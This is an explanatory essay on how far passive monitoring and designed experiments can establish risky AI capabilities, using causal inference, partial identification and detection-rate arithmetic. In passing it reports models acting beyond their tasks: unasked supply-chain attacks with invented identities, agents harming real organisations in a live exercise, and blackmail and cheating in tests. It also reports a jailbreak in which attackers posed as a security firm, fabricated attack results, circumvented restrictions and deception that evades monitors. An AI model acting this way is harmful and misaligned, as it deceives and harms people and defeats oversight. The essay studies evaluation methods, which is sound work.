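# Designed experiments and passive observation as evidence about risky AI capabilities

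## Risk claims, restrictions and two ways of learning about them

Passive observation and designed experiments are the two main ways of finding out whether an AI system could cause serious harm. An observer watches what happens in ordinary use, while an experimenter changes something on purpose, for example by switching off a safety filter in a laboratory, and records what the system then does. The choice between these methods matters because developers rarely release a powerful system without restrictions. They train it to refuse some requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and limit who may use it. These measures protect the public, but they also make it hard to tell what the system could do without them.

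One recent claim of this kind is that GPT-6.2 Astra, without its cyber safeguards, could break into a company network unaided. It comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), in which the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help. AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off and warned that the results do not describe the models as the public gets them.

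Suppose nobody had run the test, and an analyst had to judge the claim from the public record alone. If a year passed after release with no report of an unaided break-in by the model, the analyst could not tell why from that record. The model might lack the ability, or it might have the ability and refuse to use it. OpenAI gives a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, the slightly older of the two models, on its set of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's refusals), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Few skilled attackers may have tried, or a victim may never have traced a break-in to an AI system.

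### Capability, propensity and harm

People arguing about whether a system is dangerous often conflate what it can do, what it tends to do unasked, and how much real-world damage would result, but each of these needs its own evidence.

Capability is what a model can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. On the philosophical account in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The same framework separates competence, having the ability, from performance, showing it. Testing for a capability therefore requires a serious attempt under favourable conditions, and success is stronger evidence than failure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Astra's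 result comes close to settling what it can do on that network, but Sol's leaves open whether it lacks the ability or needed better tools, more time or a different prompt. Negative results generally have this weakness, and according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

Propensity is how often a model does something without being asked. A break-in test cannot measure this because the model is told to break in. Measuring it requires many runs in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave but no instruction to do so. AISI ran such a study on GPT-6 Astra, described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. When the researchers did not specify whether the model could use the internet, it targeted simulated software projects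 outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%. It wrote malicious contributions and invented identities to deceive the developers. An easier method is to ask a model what it would do, and most current safety assessments work roughly that way. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects that such answers do not show how safe an agent is.

The two properties also differ in their mathematics. Test theory usually gives the probability that a subject succeeds at a task as

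P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the subject's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that a tendency can hurt in either direction, so they multiply two such curves, one rising at a lower limit and one falling at an upper limit. The result is a hill. One of their items offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless chooser misses it and so does a timid one, though both can do the arithmetic.

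Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used prompts to push six families of models towards one extreme or the other of four mild tendencies, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue. They found that propensity and capability together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. They use "propensity" for any systematic tendency, not only for unasked behaviour. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the method to further traits. It is not yet known whether the method would forecast something as rare and consequential as an unasked attack.

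Harm depends on both properties, but also on who has access, how many of them try, whether the safeguards hold, how quickly defenders notice, and what the damage costs to repair. Test networks leave much of this out. AISI acknowledged earlier in 2026 that its simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than its predecessors, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. Evidence about harm has to come from records of real attacks, studies of defence, and trials of uplift, which is the difference between what people achieve with access to an AI system and what similar people achieve without it.

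It is easy to confuse a claim about what a model can do with a forecast of the damage it will cause. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability, which by its definition means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Because the rating is conditional, a forecast of damage would also have to consider who will have those tools and that access, and what obstacles they will face.

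### Restrictions and the ways of studying them

A restriction is anything that limits what an AI system can do or who can use it, such as cutting an AI agent off from the internet. A safeguard is a restriction built into the model or its service to block harmful use. For example, OpenAI has its model refuse more kinds of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Releasing a model to a few chosen customers is a restriction but not a safeguard in this sense.

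Passive observation means collecting evidence from use that would have happened anyway, without changing any condition in order to learn. AISI analysed 177,000 tools for AI agents to find out what tasks agents perform. Such data are good evidence of what happens but poor evidence of why. If companies that use AI suffer fewer break-ins, the AI may be the reason, or those companies may employ better security staff. Statisticians call the second possibility confounding, in which a common cause makes two things vary together even if neither affects the other. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats usage logs as support for claims of association only.

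In a designed experiment, researchers change a condition according to a plan fixed in advance and compare the outcome with what happens without the change. AISI's study of unasked attacks included a second condition in which the researchers explicitly forbade internet access. Attacks occurred in 12% of runs without this instruction and in 0.4% (2 of 500) with it. If nothing else differed between the conditions, the instruction caused the drop.

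The comparison is the hard part, because nobody can see the same case both with and without the change. In studies of people, researchers use a control group. For example, some volunteers attempt a task with an AI model while the control group attempts it with a search engine. Measuring the same volunteers before and after they get the model does not replace a control group, because they may improve with practice. If volunteers chose their own group, the keen and skilled ones might all choose the AI, so researchers assign them at random, for instance by tossing a coin for each person. The volunteers in the two groups then differ only by chance, which matters less as the groups get larger. Comparisons are easier with software, because researchers can start the same model from the same point five hundred times, which they cannot do with a person.

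Sometimes a restriction changes for reasons unrelated to research, which creates a natural experiment. A company short of servers might open a new AI feature in one country a month before another, and researchers could compare the two countries in the meantime. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists who run trials of AI assistance, one of whom thought such phased launches were an underused opportunity. The comparison is reliable only if the reason for the timing is unrelated to the risk being studied. If a company launches first where it expects the least trouble, the result will look reassuring whatever the feature does.

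By these definitions, the headline result on Zero Energy shows how fast capability has grown, but it does not measure how much the safeguards achieve. All three models it compares ran with safeguards off, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

### What it means to resolve a risk estimate

Evidence resolves a claim to the extent that it would have looked different if the claim were false, so even a very large body of evidence can leave a claim entirely unresolved.

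Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, makes this exact. Call the claim H and the evidence E. Then

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) ÷ [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)].

Suppose that the analyst starts by giving a 30% chance to the claim that the model without safeguards could break into a company network unaided. The evidence is the quiet year. If the safeguards work, a quiet year is very likely even for a capable model, say 98%, with the other 2% left for mistaken reports. For an incapable model it is also 98%. The new estimate is

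0.30 × 0.98 ÷ (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.98) = 0.294 ÷ 0.98 = 0.30.

The analyst is back at 30%. Ten more quiet years under the same safeguards would change nothing.

The result depends on the two likelihoods being equal, and someone might fairly dispute that because safeguards sometimes fail. If a capable model would occasionally have got past them, so that the chance of a quiet year given H is only 90%, the estimate falls to about 28%. The clean record is then evidence against H, but only weak evidence. It becomes weaker as the safeguards improve, which is awkward for any developer who wants to reassure the public about both its safeguards and the underlying model.

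By comparison, suppose that a capable model would pass a test with the safeguards off 90% of the time, and that an incapable one would pass 5% of the time because of some flaw in the set-up. A pass raises the analyst's estimate that the model is capable from 30% to about 89%, and a failure lowers it to about 4%. These figures are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but they show why an afternoon of testing can outweigh years of records on this claim.

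On a different claim the quiet year does very well. Take the proposition that the released model, safeguards and all, is causing break-ins every week which victims can trace to it. Had that been true, the year would have looked quite different. So it makes little sense to call a body of evidence strong or weak until someone has said which claim it is for. (The formal version of this idea is identifiability: whether the value of an effect follows from the data and the stated assumptions, given enough data.)

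An unresolved risk estimate does not mean the risk is low. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests relevant to whether people could lose control of AI systems, and rates the plausibility of that outcome as weak on present evidence. It attributes the rating to the immaturity of the tests and adds that the rating is "not a determination that loss-of-control risk is low".

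### The first case for waiting, and for testing

The first argument for waiting is safety, because someone who only watches lifts no restriction and so creates no new danger, whereas a test can. In the summer of 2026 AISI ran a cyber exercise with live internet access and the developers' filters off, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. Ordinary use is also realistic in ways that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, since it involves real users, alert defenders and the safeguards as the public encounters them. Describing a cybersecurity study, one specialist interviewed by Paskov and colleagues worried that nobody should care about the result if the tasks were unrealistic. Real use can also reveal unexpected behaviour, which developers often discover only after release.

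Testing can cover conditions that never occur in ordinary use. If every released copy of a model has its filters on, usage data cannot show how it behaves with them off, so somebody has to test that deliberately. AISI gave a similar reason for its choices in the summer exercise, saying it wanted to measure what the models could do in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. An observer who waits for evidence that a model can do serious damage may also get it only after the damage has happened. But tests can miss risks too, because researchers can only study the routes to harm that they thought to include. Another interviewee said that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

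Much of the disagreement stems from how long people expect the restriction to last. A model's safeguards seem unlikely to hold permanently. If they did, its abilities without them would matter little in practice, and waiting would do little harm. AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can run them outside the developer's own filters. AISI also cautioned that the finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the larger jumps in capability of 2026. If they do, the period when a dangerous ability exists only behind a company's safeguards may be a matter of months.

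## What can be inferred about a restriction that is never lifted

A year without incidents while safeguards are working gives no reason to change an estimate of what a model could do without them. Causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with the effects of actions, explains why, and also how much an analyst can still conclude from such a record.

Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 past requests to its model for help with something that could do serious harm. A filter applied to 9,800 of them. The other 200 came from vetted researchers whom the developer had exempted from the filter. No harm followed from any of the 10,000. The developer wants to know how often harm would have followed if there had been no filter.

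### Potential outcomes and the three levels

In statistical terms, each request has two potential outcomes. Y(off) is 1 if serious harm would follow with the filter off and 0 if it would not, and Y(on) is the same with the filter on. The developer can observe only one outcome per request, Y(off) for the 200 unguarded requests and Y(on) for the 9,800 guarded ones, but wants the average of Y(off) over all 10,000. The effect of removing the filter is that average minus the average of Y(on).

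The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses different notation for the same question. Let S be the state of the filter and Y the harm that occurred. P(Y = 1 | S = off) is the rate of harm among the requests that happened to be unfiltered, whoever sent them, while P(Y = 1 | do(S = off)) is the rate that would result if somebody switched the filter off for every request.

These two numbers can differ greatly. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical population in which doctors usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure and rarely to anyone else. Only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop high blood pressure. The drug helps these patients but kills the others. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug appears effective.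 But only 25% would survive if everyone took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

Resistance confounds the comparison because it makes both receiving the drug and surviving more likely. Vetting could easily confound the developer's record in the same way. People with good intentions are more likely to pass and less likely to do harm with the answer, so the clean record of the 200 may be due to the people rather than the model.

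In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation indicates about another, as in P(Y = 1 | S = off). Intervention concerns what would happen if somebody acted, and requires the do-operator. For example, past sales do not show what will happen if a shopkeeper doubles the price, because customers react to the new price. Counterfactual questions concern a particular case that has already gone one way, such as whether harm would have followed if a filter had not refused a user's dangerous request.

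Even experiments can leave questions about what would have happened to a particular person under different conditions unanswered. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a trial in which half the patients in each group recover, treated or untreated. The treatment may do nothing, or it may cure half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. Both possibilities produce the same trial results, but only in the second would a treated patient who died have lived without the treatment.

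Their causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point to structural causal models. Such a model has a list of variables, a function that sets each variable's value from other variables and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. The operation do(S = off) replaces the function for S with the constant "off" and leaves the other functions alone. The theorem states that in almost every such model, complete knowledge of one level of the hierarchy leaves some question at a higher level unanswered.

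"Almost" here means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception. Exceptions do exist, for instance where the functions are deterministic, but only between experiments and counterfactuals. There are none between observation and intervention, because for every model there is another that produces the same observational data but different effects.

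The theorem guarantees only that some question stays open, which may not be the developer's, and it applies when the analyst assumes almost nothing about how the system works. With assumptions, observation can sometimes settle a causal question, but the analyst needs a basis for those assumptions. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, prove that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to lead in general from experimental results to counterfactuals.

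### Two worlds with the same record

The developer's question stays open if the filter is never off for anyone, and a small example proves it. In this example, harm occurs when the filter is off, the user means harm, and the model is capable of helping. Users who mean harm send 30% of dangerous requests. We can then compare a world in which the model is incapable of helping with one in which it is capable.

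| | Harm rate on record, filter always on | Harm rate if the filter were off |
|---|---|---|
| Incapable model | 0% | 0% |
| Capable model | 0% | 30% |

Any harm rate an analyst estimates from the record will be the same in both worlds. An estimate of r, between 0 and 30%, is off by r if the model is incapable and by 30% − r if it is capable. These two errors add up to 30 percentage points, so the estimate is off by at least 15 points in one of the worlds. A better method or a longer record cannot change this.

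*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves in general that, however much data a purely observational method receives, its worst-case error is at least half the largest disagreement between the explanations that fit the data. The researchers also trained image-recognition networks on 60,000 pictures of digits in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no mistakes on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits, the networks' answers departed from what the shapes implied on 26% of the edits, as often as a rule based on colour alone would have.

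With an average of 13.6 well-chosen edits per picture, Khanzadeh and colleagues could certify how a network would respond to every other edit within a set limit, which they could not do from the 60,000 pictures alone. The certificate holds only if the true explanation is among the candidates they started with. When a network bypassed a component that every candidate relied on, some certificates were invalid, and twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of the invalid ones. Experiments therefore need assumptions too, but further experiments can reveal many of the false ones.

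What fails in the two worlds is positivity. Let L stand for the characteristics of a request that affect both the filter and the harm. Positivity requires that

0 < P(S = off | L = l) < 1 for every value l that occurs.

Every relevant kind of request must sometimes be handled with the filter on and sometimes with it off. If the filter is always on, the probability that a request is handled without it is 0 for everybody. Among the 10,000 requests, that probability is 1 for vetted researchers and 0 for everyone else, which is hardly better because neither group is observed under both conditions.

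Statistical software will often produce an answer anyway. *How do causal assumptions work?* (2026) describes a hypothetical programme used in some tertiary hospitals (large specialist centres) but in no other kind of hospital. A regression estimates its effect as zero. The estimate is correct for tertiary hospitals, but an unwary reader would conclude that the programme makes no difference anywhere. A developer who concluded from data on 200 researchers that the filter was unnecessary would make the same mistake.

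More data can repair some failures of positivity. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* distinguishes combinations that are possible but missing from a dataset, which a larger dataset may contain, from combinations that cannot occur, such as a hysterectomy in a biological male. A filter that applies to every unvetted user also creates a gap that more data cannot fill, although the company can remove this one by changing its policy. Until it does, the analyst has to use something from outside the record. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) proves that without positivity the data do not in general determine a single value for the effect, unless the analyst also assumes something about the distribution of outcomes.

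### How far the record goes without assumptions

The economist Charles Manski has spent much of his career on what to do in this position. His advice, restated in Manski (2026), *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, is to begin by assuming as little as possible and to report the range of answers that remain. For the 10,000 requests, the harm rate with the filter off is a weighted average:

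harm rate = (rate among the unguarded × their share) + (rate among the guarded, had they been unguarded × their share)

= (0 × 0.02) + (q × 0.98).

The record contains no evidence about q, the rate at which the 9,800 guarded requests would have caused harm without the filter. Since q could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the overall harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 98%.

Economists call it partial identification when the data narrow the answer to a range but not to a single value. The width of the range equals the share of requests that stayed guarded. If half of all requests had been unguarded and harmless, the upper limit would have been 50%.

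The range for the effect of the filter is even wider, because nobody knows what the 200 unguarded requests would have led to with the filter on. The harm rate with the filter on lies between 0 and 2%, so removing the filter could change the rate by anywhere from −2 to +98 percentage points. When the analyst assumes nothing, the range for an effect on a yes-or-no outcome always includes zero. It also always spans 100 points, compared with 200 before seeing any data, according to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023).

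Collecting more of the same data does not narrow these ranges. If the record grew to a million requests, of which 20,000 were unguarded, still without harm, the harm rate would still lie between 0 and 98%. Manski distinguishes sampling error, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which would remain in an infinite sample.

Wide ranges have critics, including the statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a similar approach to missing survey answers in 1954 and later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Another response is to accept the simplest explanation, here that the model is harmless. Manski replies that he knows of no serious reason to think simple hypotheses more likely to be true, and that a decision-maker need not pick one hypothesis while several fit the data. On a question of safety his position is surely better, because the simplest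 explanation of the two-world record is wrong in the world where the model is dangerous, which is where the error matters.

Even a wide range can rule out some predictions. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) uses ranges of this type to check a computer simulation of human physiology against intensive-care records. The paper shows that, without strong assumptions, such records cannot establish that the simulation's predictions about treatments are correct, but a prediction outside the range must be wrong. The developer's record could likewise disprove a forecast of harm, but with 2% of requests unguarded, the forecast would have to put the harm rate above 98%.

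### What changes if the 200 are drawn by lot

Now suppose that the developer had drawn the 200 unguarded requests at random from all 10,000, and again saw no harm. If the harm rate without the filter is p, one unguarded request is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all 200 are harmless with probability

(1 − p)^200.

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149, or about 1.5%.

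If the true rate of harm were above 1.5%, a random sample of 200 would have contained at least one harm more than 95% of the time.

Taking natural logarithms simplifies the equation to 200p ≈ 3, because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. If no events occur in n trials, the upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require this rule when a suspected side effect has not appeared in trials, and they advise against using spontaneous reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The rule assumes that any harm would have been noticed, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm.

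So the same 200 harmless requests support an upper limit of either 98% or 1.5%, depending on how they came to be unguarded.

1. For an unguarded request, the observed outcome is Y(off). The harm rate among the 200 is therefore the average of Y(off) among the 200.
2. The lottery ignores who sent a request and why. Apart from chance differences, the average of Y(off) is then the same among the 200 as among the 9,800.
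3. The unknown q can therefore be replaced by the rate among the 200. If that rate is a, the weighted average becomes 0.02a + 0.98a = a, so the observed rate estimates the rate for all 10,000.
4. The same argument holds for Y(on) and the guarded requests. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the average effect of removing the filter.

With vetted researchers, step 2 fails. The lottery replaces the developer's rule for choosing who goes unguarded with a random choice unrelated to intent. It also ensures positivity by giving every request a 2% chance of being unguarded. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* notes that outside a trial researchers must assume positivity. The main advantage of a lottery is that nobody has to list the confounders, because it balances intent, skill and patience on average, along with any confounders the developer failed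 to think of.

All this applies to an ideal experiment, in which everyone gets the condition assigned to them and researchers learn every outcome. If the developer never learned the outcomes of 20 of the 200 requests, the harm rate among the 200 could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the 1.5% limit would no longer hold.

Without a lottery, a developer can still bring the upper limit below 98% by assuming a maximum for how much more dangerous unvetted users are than vetted researchers. Almost anyone would accept the weaker assumption that they are at least as dangerous, but it could only raise the lower limit. Suppose unvetted users are at most ten times as dangerous, and the 200 requests are typical of vetted researchers, whose rate is then at most 1.5%. The rate for everyone else is at most 15%, and the overall limit is about 14.7%. This large improvement comes almost entirely from the factor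 of ten, which nobody measured. Manski uses the term "law of decreasing credibility" for the general pattern that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

### When observation is enough

Sometimes an analyst knows why some cases went one way and others another. If a set of recorded characteristics L accounts for everything that influences both the condition and the outcome, then within each value of L the condition is as good as random. The analyst can compare like with like and average the results over the whole population:

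P(Y = 1 | do(S = off)) = Σ P(Y = 1 | S = off, L = l) × P(L = l), summed over the values l.

This is back-door adjustment, so called because it closes the indirect routes by which a common cause connects the condition to the outcome. It works for the invented drug because the doctors decide whom to treat by blood pressure alone. Among treated patients, everyone with high blood pressure survives, as do about 1.6% of the others. High blood pressure affects 23.75% of the population, so the survival rate if everyone took the drug is 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016, or about 25%. This is the correct rate, calculated from observational records alone.

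Reweighting was possible because the doctors gave the drug to some patients of each type, so positivity held, and because blood pressure was the only source of confounding. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* cautions that researchers usually cannot fully test assumptions like the second one and have to justify them from theory or other evidence. Reweighting cannot be applied to the 10,000 requests, because they include no unguarded requests from unvetted users.

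An instrument can help when important confounders are missing from the record. An instrument changes who is exposed to a condition but has no other connection with the outcome. Manski gives the example of three clinicians whose patients are assumed to respond alike to a treatment. The clinicians' separate records give ranges for the survival rate of 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. The true rate must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%.

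Something similar could happen to the developer. Suppose it assigns dangerous requests to servers purely by load, and on one server the filter fails for 40% of them, without any harm. Then at most 60% of the dangerous requests on that server would cause harm without the filter. As load has nothing to do with users' intentions, the same limit applies to every other server. It applies even if skilled users caused the failures, because the calculation assumes nothing about which requests got through. Outages, legal orders and leaks sometimes provide such instruments.

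Researchers disagree about what to report from an instrument. Under further assumptions it yields an exact effect, but only for "compliers", the people whose exposure the instrument changed. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) recommends reporting that figure alongside the range for the whole population, because two datasets can produce the same range even when only one shows a clear effect for compliers. Manski objects that policymakers seldom need to know the effect on compliers. He seems to be right about decisions to remove a filter altogether, since removal would also affect the users who would never get past it by accident.

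If scientists know the functions in a structural causal model, as they may in Newtonian physics, they can calculate the effect of an action nobody has taken. Partial knowledge of the mechanism may be enough. For example, surgical patients also receive anaesthesia, so researchers cannot simply use hospital records to compare surgery with and without it. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (2025) separates the two effects by assuming that one of the treatments influences the outcome only through intermediate steps that researchers can measure and that the other treatment does not affect.

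Inferring a restriction's effect from knowledge of the mechanism is less promising for a language model. The dependable way to find out how the model answers a dangerous request without its filter is to run it without the filter, which is an experiment. This is true even though the developer has every number in the model and in that sense knows the mechanism completely. What users then do with the answer depends on mechanisms that nobody has written down.

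### What randomisation leaves open

The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal validity, meaning that a result is credible for the people studied, from external validity, meaning that it carries over to others. Randomisation secures only internal validity, and Manski stresses that ideal experiments have no inherent advantage in external validity. The limit of 1.5% holds for the 10,000 requests from which the developer drew its sample. Those requests include none from people who never asked because they expected a refusal, and some of these people would start asking if the developer announced that the filter was gone.

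The calculation also assumes that what happens to one request does not affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call violations of this assumption interference. Suppose a user receives an unguarded answer and posts it on a forum, where a user whose request was refused finds and uses it. The harm then counts against the guarded group, and the filter looks less useful than it is. Scale matters too, because defenders who can deal with the consequences of 200 unguarded answers may not cope with 10,000. Observational methods have the same problem. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) also assumes no interference when it derives the worst-case ranges, so even the limit of 98% depends on that assumption.

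Rare outcomes are the hardest to rule out by direct trial. A rate of 1.5% would still mean 150 harmful outcomes in 10,000 requests, which is too many if the harm is serious. To lower the upper limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need 30,000 unguarded requests without harm, and to lower it to one in a million, the developer would need three million. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the first of these trials would cause three harmful outcomes on average. The same holds for any rate p, because the trial needs 3/p requests. A developer who wants to rule out a rare catastrophe this way therefore has to accept a real chance of causing one, unless the test can stop short of the harm itself.

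## Monitoring of deployed systems

A popular AI service handles millions of requests in normal use, though with its safeguards on, and reading the records afterwards exposes nobody to new danger. Monitoring, the systematic form of passive observation, is therefore attractive for studying rare harms, which are hard to rule out with a direct trial. However, it counts only the harms that somebody noticed in the uses being monitored.

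### Where the records come from

Developers' threat reports are the best-known source. A team inside the company uses classifiers (programs that sort text into permitted and suspicious) to help find accounts that break its rules, then bans those accounts and publishes some of the cases. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the company, as in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which describes an investigation of a group in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp.

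Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes similar reports. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so they are a poor basis for estimating how inventive the average attacker is. Anthropic also tries to judge uplift from how far AI changed the speed, scale and depth of each operation. Investigators have no control group, so they have to rely on what they know of how such attackers worked before.

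Usage logs are better suited to counting. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 actions to a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

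Anthropic had caught every account in the study, and the researchers kept only those they knew enough about to classify. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Detection would not have had to improve very much to explain all of it. The odds that an account in the sample was at medium risk or above rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. The same rise would have appeared without any change among attackers if Anthropic had become two and a half times better at catching such accounts, relative to low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues also report that requests for help in developing attack tools fell 12%, while searches for accounts on a victim's system rose 8.9%. This shift fits a real change among attackers, but the evidence comes from the same caught accounts.

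Incident databases collect cases from many organisations, mostly from news reports and published documents. The OECD runs one in which AI writes the summaries. Its entry *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) illustrates a typical problem. The entry covers a laboratory study of emotion-like states inside a Claude model, which resorted to blackmail and cheating in simulations, and no real-world harm occurred. Anyone counting entries to see whether AI is doing more damage has to remove cases like this first.

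Databases also depend on who is willing to publish. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, drew 24 of the cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* from public sources, and 21 of those came from Anthropic's system cards, the documents that accompany its new models. A ranking of developers by number of entries would therefore largely reflect how openly they report incidents. Another 18 cases came from METR's own tests. METR had found more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated, and picked the ones it considered most interesting.

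A developer can also search the stored transcripts of what its models wrote and did. These contain far more detail than a news report, but until recently few developers searched their evaluation records extensively. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the summer of 2026 the company monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, automatically and after the fact.

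### A campaign that settled a claim

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations in several countries, and attributed the operation to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The attackers had posed as employees of legitimate security firms to get Claude to cooperate. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while the AI carried out an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic based this estimate partly on the pace of the operation, which reached several actions per second, too fast for a human operator.

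Until then, someone could have argued that an AI model was unable to do most of the work in a real intrusion, or that the safeguards on a commercial model would always prevent it. A single confirmed case refutes both claims. Under Bayes's rule, such a case has zero probability if these intrusions are impossible, so observing one raises the probability that they are possible to 100% from any starting point above zero.

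The campaign does not show how common such attacks are, because nobody knows how many similar ones escaped notice. It also does not show how much AI helped, because there is no comparison with the same attackers working without it. They might have broken into fewer organisations, or the same number more slowly. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The logs do not show whether the time saved by using Claude exceeded the time spent checking.

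A month before Anthropic's report, OpenAI had written that attackers continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks" for speed and gained no novel offensive capability from its models. The two findings are mostly compatible. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools, and the novelty was how much of the work of running them it had handed to the AI. Each company also saw only its own customers. By September 2026 Anthropic had found the same way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. This makes it unlikely that the 2025 campaign was a one-off, but it does not show what share of attackers work this way.

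Real attacks also involve conditions that are hard to reproduce in tests, such as the active defenders missing from AISI's simulated networks. One suspected Russian espionage group in Anthropic's 2026 report, which had targeted more than 20 organisations, used AI agents to check whether real security products recognised its tools and to rebuild the tools when they did. Attackers with their own money and plans will try combinations that no test designer has thought of, which is the best reason to keep monitoring deployed systems even where tests are good.

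### The chance of noticing

Suppose that a company monitors a million sessions and flags none of them as harmful. What this says about the true rate of harm depends on how good the monitor is. Let r be the share of sessions that are harmful and d the probability that the monitor flags a harmful session. A session is then both harmful and flagged with probability

r × d.

With no flags in n sessions, the rule of three puts the upper limit on this product, at 95% confidence, at 3/n. Dividing by d gives the limit on the true rate:

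r ≤ 3 ÷ (n × d).

| Share of harmful sessions the monitor catches | Upper limit on the true rate | Harmful sessions this allows in a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0003% | 3 |
| One in 10 | 0.003% | 30 |
| One in 100 | 0.03% | 300 |
| One in 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |

Very different amounts of harmful use can produce the same monitoring record. A company with 30 harmful sessions and a monitor that catches one in ten should expect three flags on average, as should a company with 3,000 harmful sessions and a monitor that catches one in a thousand. Observing more sessions would give a more precise estimate of the product of the rate of harmful sessions (r) and the monitor's detection rate (d), but would never separate the two, which makes this an identification problem in Manski's sense.

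Published monitoring rates can understate how often a behaviour occurs if it is hard to detect. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its model Mythos Preview, gives a rate below 0.01% for completions (single outputs of the model) in which the model circumvented a restriction. The monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. For clumsy violations that leave obvious traces, the flagged rate may be close to the true one. But a model that deceives well is by definition hard to catch, so d, the probability of detection, may be very small for the behaviour that would matter most.

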